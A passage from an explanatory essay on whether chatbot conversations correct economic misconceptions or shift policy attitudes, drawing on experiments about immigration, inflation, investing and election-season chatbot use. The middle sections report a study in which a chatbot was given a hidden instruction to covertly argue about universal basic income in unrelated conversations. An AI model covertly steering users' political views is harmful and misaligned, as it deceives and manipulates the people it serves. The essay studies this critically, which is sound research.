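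Both experiments show that a short conversation can shift a policy attitude, and the first shows that some of the shift can last for a month. Neither tests whether a conversation corrects false beliefs, because an attitude in the middle of the scale is no more accurate than one at either end.

### Correct facts about immigration

Walter's chatbot argued about the policy itself, whereas a chatbot that corrects a misconception leaves the user to decide what the corrected fact means for policy. Experiments on immigration suggest that people often accept a correction without changing their views on the policy. These experiments used short written statements, so a conversation might change those views more.

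Americans tend to overestimate the share of immigrants in the US population. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019) reports seven survey experiments in which Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin told some participants the true share. Those participants gave more accurate estimates, but their attitudes to immigration barely changed.

Alexis Grigorieff, Christopher Roth and Diego Ubfal suspected that the number of immigrants was the wrong fact to correct. In *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?* (2020), they gave Americans five statistics, including immigrants' unemployment and incarceration rates. This improved people's attitudes towards legal immigrants already in the country, mostly among Republicans and others who started with negative views. The improvement was still there a month later, but views on immigration policy changed much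 less.

Correct information can remind people of something they dislike. In *Immigration and Redistribution* (2023), Alberto Alesina, Armando Miano and Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed people in six Western countries about how much governments should do to reduce inequality. Just asking people about immigrants before asking about redistribution made them less willing to support it. Telling them the true number and origins of immigrants did not undo this, and seems to have worked mainly as another reminder of immigration. A story about a hard-working immigrant did slightly better, but not enough to cancel the effect of bringing up the subject.

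A chatbot correcting the belief that each immigrant takes a citizen's job has to talk about immigration for several minutes with someone who may also think that immigrants commit more crime or cost too much in benefits. That person could come away with a more accurate view of the labour market and still want lower immigration as much as before.

Keeping the same attitude after a correction isn't necessarily irrational. Someone who learns that there are fewer immigrants than they thought may still think the number is too high. If they objected to crowded schools or illegal entry, their view never depended much on immigrants' share of the population.

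### The beliefs an attitude rests on

Researchers can test that possibility if they can find out which beliefs matter to each person. In *When Information Affects Attitudes*, Velez, Liu and Clifford (2025) had a language model ask people about an issue they felt strongly about and the reasons for their position. They distinguish focal beliefs, which a person describes as central to their attitude, from distal beliefs, which bear on the same issue but which the person didn't mention.

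They then randomly assigned each person to read a counter-argument against the focal belief, a counter-argument against a distal belief, or a placebo text. The counter-arguments weakened both kinds of belief, and both were still weaker about a week later. But arguing against the focal belief changed people's attitudes more, and for longer, than arguing against the distal one.

This result helps to explain the immigration experiments. If the share of immigrants is a distal belief for most people, they can correct it completely and have little reason to reconsider their attitude toward immigration. The result is also evidence against the view that people choose a policy first and make up reasons for it later. If they did, refuting the reason a person called central should change their attitude no more than refuting any other.

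A simple formula captures the idea, where relevance is how far support for the policy falls when a belief falls by one point:

change in support = relevance × change in belief

Suppose the woman in the invented rent-control conversation rates her support for rent control at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. She mostly cares about her aunt, so her belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing has a relevance of only 0.2, while her belief that nothing else would keep her aunt in the building has a relevance of 0.6.

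The chatbot convinces her that rent control reduces the supply of housing, and her belief that it helps falls from 75 to 15. Her support for the policy changes by:

0.2 × (−60) = −12

She now supports rent control at 68. She has accepted the economists' answer to the question in the survey and would still vote for the policy. If the chatbot instead told her about rent subsidies, and her belief that only rent control could protect her aunt fell from 90 to 60, her support would change by:

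0.6 × (−30) = −18

A change in belief half as large would move her attitude further, because more of her attitude depends on it.

However, the chatbot has to be careful about what it disputes. Rent control can protect existing tenants like her aunt, as it did in San Francisco, so an honest chatbot can't tell her that the protection is imaginary, even though that might be the quickest way to change her vote. It can tell her about other ways to protect those tenants and what each would cost.

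Her continued support for rent control is therefore no evidence that the correction failed. A researcher would miss most of what she learned by measuring only her policy attitude. Measuring only her belief might lead the researcher to wrongly expect her to vote differently.

New facts may have more influence on weak attitudes than on attitudes that rest on something other than facts, such as ideas of fairness. Elmendorf and colleagues' explanations of housing supply dealt with weak attitudes, while in Stantcheva's research people's views on tax rested on ideas of fairness.

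### Changes in what people do

Walter also gave people a chance to act on their new views. After the Ukraine experiment, they could open a newspaper article about the war, or copy a ready-made message and follow a link to contact their member of Congress. Only a few people did any of this, and the two groups did not differ significantly. In the immigration experiment, participants divided a $1 bonus between themselves and someone who disagreed with them. They gave away an average of 20 to 25 cents, whether they had talked with the chatbot, talked with a human or read the text.

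So few people clicked in the first experiment that it could have detected only a very large effect on political action. The second measured generosity towards opponents, which people with more moderate views on immigration could easily lack. Still, Elmendorf and colleagues' housing explanations also had no significant effect on whether people wrote to lawmakers.

Conversations about people's own money seem to affect behaviour more. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans on inflation in July 2026 for *What Would Jeeves Do?*. They told one randomly chosen group the recent inflation rate and gave another up to five minutes to discuss with an AI assistant what inflation meant for their spending and saving. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither.

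The four groups allowed the two economists to measure how strongly people's spending responds to the inflation they expect, with and without AI advice. Economists call this response the pass-through:

pass-through = change in spending / change in expected inflation

In an invented example, the information changes expected inflation by 2 percentage points and planned spending by $20 a month, so the pass-through is $10 per point. Among people who also talked with the AI, the same information changes expected inflation by the same 2 points but planned spending by $60 a month, so their pass-through is $30 per point. Comparing the two figures separates the effect of expecting different inflation from the effect of having advice on how to respond.

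Gorodnichenko and Heil found that the assistant's advice changed how people's expectations affected their planned and actual spending. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. But the conversation had little effect on their understanding of economic concepts, their explanations of inflation, or their uncertainty about it. The economists conclude that households may know what will happen to prices but not how to respond.

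A conversation can change what people do without teaching them much economics, and the change may not be in the direction textbook economics suggests. Someone who expects prices to rise quickly has a reason to buy a car now, but the assistant usually advised people to spend less. That advice is sensible for a family whose wages aren't keeping up with prices, but the family can follow it without understanding inflation any better. The conversations were also short and practical. Five minutes on what causes inflation might have improved people's understanding and changed their budgets less.

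Evidence from real investments supports the same conclusion. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studied customers of Mezzi, an American wealth-management platform that introduced an AI assistant in November 2024, and linked their conversations with the assistant to their subsequent trades. Using the assistant increased investment in index funds, which spread money across many companies, by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual stocks. It also reduced investors' loss of expected return from poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among those with the least diversified portfolios.

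These investors chose whether and when to start using the assistant. Baldinger partly addressed this by comparing changes among investors who started at different times, which removes fixed differences between them. This comparison can't fully rule out that some people started using the assistant because they had already decided to reorganise their savings. Trades also don't show what investors believe, since someone might buy an index fund because the assistant suggested it while still thinking that a good manager can usually beat the market.

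An investor can act on such advice immediately and keep the benefit. Someone who learns that trade deficits don't generally lower total employment can do little except vote, donate or write to a politician, and one person's vote almost never decides a country's trade policy. The spending and investment results are therefore a poor guide to how people would act on a corrected belief about economic policy.

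## How often ordinary chatbot use changes economic views

In nearly all these experiments, researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. In ordinary use, people ask chatbots to fix spreadsheets and plan holidays, and someone who believes that trade deficits destroy jobs may never mention that belief. Even a chatbot that is excellent at correcting it could therefore correct very few people.

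Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a company could shift its users' opinions by secretly changing its chatbot's instructions. They compared covert persuasion, in which a chatbot slips arguments into conversations about other things, with overt persuasion, in which the conversation is plainly devoted to changing someone's view.

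### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

The three political scientists emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them signed up for a chatbot platform the researchers had built. The platform had web search and a phone app, and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. For the first four weeks, participants did paid tasks, such as planning a trip or looking up economic data, to get used to the platform. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

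In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. They paid everyone $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, on any subject.

- A covert group of 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income.
- A control group of 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- An overt group of 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

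Under the hidden instruction, if a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, the model was to mention basic income in passing and argue for it in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. Otherwise it was not to bring up the subject.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Politicians rarely discuss it, so many Americans have no firm opinion on it, and it fits easily into conversations about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible motive for promoting it, since Sam Altman chairs a non-profit that has studied it as a response to job losses from AI.

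Support for basic income is a policy attitude, so it can't be a misconception. *The right message can shift support for universal basic income* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey experiment with more than 2,000 Americans in which values about equality and tradition shaped people's reactions more than party labels did. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against basic income when talking with supporters and for it when talking with opponents. Their experiment therefore measures how far a chatbot can move people in either direction, but does not measure accuracy.

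| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Effect on a five-point scale (points) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on a $1,500 monthly basic income (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The effect on the covert group is barely distinguishable from zero. Seven weekly surveys repeated one of the questions during the experiment, and none showed a significant difference between the covert group and the others. The effect also showed no sign of building up over time.

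The tenfold gap somewhat overstates the advantage of the overt conversation, because people in the overt group answered the questions straight after it, while someone in the covert group might have last seen an argument weeks earlier. If the overt effect faded as quickly as the opinion changes among Hackenburg and colleagues' British participants, 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations would remain after a month, still about four times the covert effect. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later that would have measured the fading directly, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

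### Receiving the argument

A persuasive message works only if people receive it and accept it. Velez and colleagues expected almost everyone in the covert group to see basic income mentioned at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and suggested questions about economic topics to the home page. All three groups got these additions, so the comparison stayed fair.

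Despite this encouragement, 40 percent of the covert group had never seen a mention of basic income by the end, and the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

The chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing for the side it had been assigned. When it was instructed to oppose the policy, it often began by acknowledging the benefits. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who received an argument for the intended side by only 51 percentage points.

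This figure allows an estimate of the effect on the people who did receive an argument. If the instruction made no difference to anyone else, the whole average effect must have come from about half the group, and that half must have moved about twice as far as the average:

effect on those who received the argument = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067

The published estimate of the effect on people who received the argument, calculated from unrounded figures, is 0.068 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.136. If lack of exposure were the only reason for the tenfold gap, this estimate should have been close to the 0.36 found for the overt conversation. Lack of exposure explains roughly a factor of two. The remaining factor of five arises because the argument moved the people who received it less than the overt conversation did, though the difference in timing probably accounts for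 part of that.

### Accepting the argument

People whose conversations gave the covert chatbot more chances to bring up basic income were no more persuaded by it. Velez and colleagues estimated those chances by testing how often the chatbot would have found an opening in each person's conversations from the first four weeks. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest.

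The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt conversations. Conversations with many facts tend to persuade more, so it isn't surprising that a remark at the end of budgeting advice did little.

Some of the effect may have faded before the final survey. Among people who had a conversation where basic income could come up in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14 standard deviations. Among those who had one in the seven days before, it was 0.087. This is only weak evidence of fading, because the researchers looked for the pattern after seeing the main result, and people who were chatting about money that day may differ from the rest.

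An earlier test on the same platform suggests that secrecy wasn't the obstacle to persuasion. In July, the researchers randomly gave participants either a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health or one that presented both sides. They then paid everyone to discuss social media. Attitudes in the persuasion group were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable, five times the covert effect for basic income. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and indistinguishable from zero after about nine weeks.

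One of the five questions in that test was about expert opinion rather than people's own views. It was whether scientists agree that social media harms mental health. Participants' belief that scientists agree fell by 0.19 standard deviations, as much as on any other question, and was still about 0.1 standard deviations lower eight weeks later. A mistaken belief about what experts think is more like an economic misconception than support for basic income is. A chatbot with a hidden agenda might therefore distort people's idea of what economists think, if people talk to it about economics at all.

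### Whether users noticed

People in the covert group were more likely than the control group to say that the platform was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it (by 0.11 each). Their trust in it hardly differed, and they didn't send measurably fewer messages, although they were paid for their conversations.

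Covert persuasion had small effects on users and brought the persuader little benefit. It moved attitudes to basic income by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and reduced willingness to keep using the platform by 0.14 points. A company could argue more forcefully, but people would notice that too. Users rated the overt chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment suggests that users who suspect a political bias are harder to persuade.

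An outside auditor could also catch the company by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions. A hidden instruction has to affect the answers, so the auditor could see when they begin to favour one side.

A determined company could probably persuade users more than this experiment did. It could train the model to persuade, which Velez and colleagues didn't try, and its users wouldn't have signed a consent form mentioning persuasive information. But other features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual, such as the little-discussed topic and the suggested questions about economics. The sample was also politically unbalanced, with 52 percent Democrats and 16 percent Republicans.

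### How often people discuss economic policy with a chatbot

The same limit on exposure applies to a chatbot that corrects misconceptions. It can't correct a belief about immigrants and jobs if the user never talks about immigration. Velez and colleagues counted how often several subjects came up on their platform:

| Subject | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Everyday money and work | 4.5% |
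| Economic problems | 1.8% |
| War in Iran | 0.7% |
| Immigration | 0.3% |
| Abortion | 0.04% |

People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each over the eight weeks. At these rates, a typical person would have had about one conversation on economic problems, and only one in five would have had one about immigration. Few of the immigration conversations would have been about whether each job an immigrant takes leaves one fewer for citizens.

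Data from commercial chatbots show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, including homework on public policy and questions about government services. Of all the conversations, 0.51 percent were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent were requests for advice on how to vote. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) notes that the 0.01 percent figure was the upper end of the confidence interval.

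A stricter definition gives a much lower figure. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used Anthropic's data from April and May to count conversations whose main topic was politics and public records. That topic made up about half a percent of American conversations and ranked 66th of 189, level with home furnishing. Nearly half of these conversations ended in an explanation, compared with less than a fifth of other conversations, and only 3 percent ended in advice or a recommendation. This is fairly encouraging for correcting economic misconceptions, because a chatbot asked to explain rent control has a chance to mention the housing supply.

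People use chatbots more for politics around elections. Free Systems estimated that holding a primary in May raised a state's share of political conversations by about 20 percent. On Election Day in November, about 10 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help deciding.

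None of these figures measures how often people ask about the economic claims in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. Claude's users may also be unusual. In surveys from March and April 2026, Epoch AI found that only about 3 to 4 percent of American adults had used Claude in the past week.

The effect of chatbot use also depends on how people ask their questions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Rand, one of the psychologists behind the conspiracy-belief experiment, gave a chatbot an hour-long video of a school board candidates' forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. Friends who followed local politics endorsed his picks, but Rand warned that AI tends to reflect users' biases. A voter who asks which candidate will stop trade deficits from destroying jobs may get a useful list of candidates without any comment on whether trade deficits destroy jobs.

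### The cost of starting a conversation

Campaigns and public bodies have to recruit people to have persuasive conversations with a chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much this costs compared with advertising. In its experiments on policy attitudes, chatbots were about as persuasive as human-made videos or campaign ads once people were exposed to them. On immigration, both had raised support by about 5 percentage points when measured a month later.

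The researchers then paid for advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If one conversation in twenty changes a mind, as in the experiment, the cost per person persuaded is:

3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74

Offering people $1 to take part reduced this to $53. The estimated cost was $48 when recruiting through Prolific and $100 with non-skippable YouTube advertisements.

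The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of an assumption. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14 percent, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1 percent, so an effect of 5 percentage points became 0.05. They didn't reduce the chatbot's effect at all. At $50 per 1,000 views, the two assumptions give very different costs for advertising:

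with 1 percent surviving: 0.05 / 0.0005 = $100

with 14 percent surviving: 0.05 / 0.007 ≈ $7

Here one ad view costs $0.05, so the median expert's answer implies that advertising would be far cheaper than the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people recruited through Prolific were more willing to engage with it than those who came through Meta.

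Recruitment would also be hard to expand. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, fewer than 1 in 100 wrote the chatbot two or more messages. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 changed votes. A university or government agency trying to correct economic misconceptions would face the same costs, and it might pay for conversations with people who don't hold those misconceptions.

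### Rare conversations and very many users

This evidence could mean that persuasive conversations are too rare to matter. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is still no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can now use highly persuasive AI. Such effects would be hard to detect, though, because nobody publishes real-world trials that randomly assign voters to chatbots.

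However, a tiny share of an enormous number of conversations can still involve a lot of people. Free Systems compares chatbots to Facebook, where politics made up about 6 percent of what people saw, but many still thought the site could shape elections. Velez and colleagues also accept that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

A rough calculation suggests that a chatbot covertly supporting one side of a ballot measure could decide only a close vote. Suppose 10 million people vote, 4 percent of them use the chatbot, and it moves its users by 1 percentage point, as in the experiment. Then 4,000 votes change, or 0.04 percent of the total. If half the voters use it, 50,000 votes change, or 0.5 percent. These are high estimates because they assume that users talk to the chatbot as often as Velez and colleagues' paid participants did, and that all of them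 start on the other side. The confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero.

Small effects on beliefs may matter because they have longer to build up than effects on an election, which has a fixed date. A chatbot could repeat the same error about trade or tax for years to everyone who asks. The weekly surveys found no build-up over eight weeks, which is some evidence against this concern, but those users saw only a few sentences each. People may also come to rely on chatbots more. In 2024, Anthropic reported that less than 1 percent of conversations with Claude touched on elections. That was an overall figure, so it can't be compared directly with the 5 percent on a single day in 2026, but many more people now have the chance to ask.

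On current evidence, secretly instructing a chatbot to persuade its users seems to be a weak way to change their economic views. This conclusion doesn't apply to what chatbots openly tell people who ask.

### People who ask their own economic questions

The experiment by Velez and colleagues can't show whether ordinary chatbot use, such as asking whether immigrants take jobs and getting a plain answer, changed anyone's views. Everyone in it used a chatbot for eight weeks. The control group's version had no special instruction about economics, but there was no group without a chatbot to compare it with.

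A plain answer could be much more effective than a covert aside. The user has chosen the subject, wants to know the answer and will probably get several paragraphs about it. The user also has less reason to be suspicious, because the answer has no hidden purpose. But Velez and colleagues expect the people who raise politics with a chatbot to be the most politically engaged, whose attitudes are usually the hardest to change. Someone may also ask only to get support for what they already think, and an undirected conversation about a misconception can entrench it.

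The closest evidence comes from personal finance. Investors in Baldinger's study chose their own questions and then traded differently. This suggests that asking a chatbot questions of one's own choosing can change behaviour, at least where the answer helps the person asking. In Gorodnichenko and Heil's study, people learned little economics from conversations about inflation, but these took place in a paid survey rather than in ordinary use.

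A direct test would measure people's economic misconceptions first and then leave them to use a chatbot as they pleased. For a random half, the chatbot would give the economists' view whenever the user raised one of the topics, and for the other half it would answer as usual. Rarity would make the effect hard to detect. If one person in five discussed immigration and each such conversation had the same effect as the overt one about basic income, the average difference between the groups would be:

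0.20 × 0.36 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

An experiment as large as Velez and colleagues' could barely detect that, since its margin of error was about 0.035. But if only a quarter of the conversations about immigration turned to jobs, the average difference would be about 0.02, and such an experiment would probably miss it.
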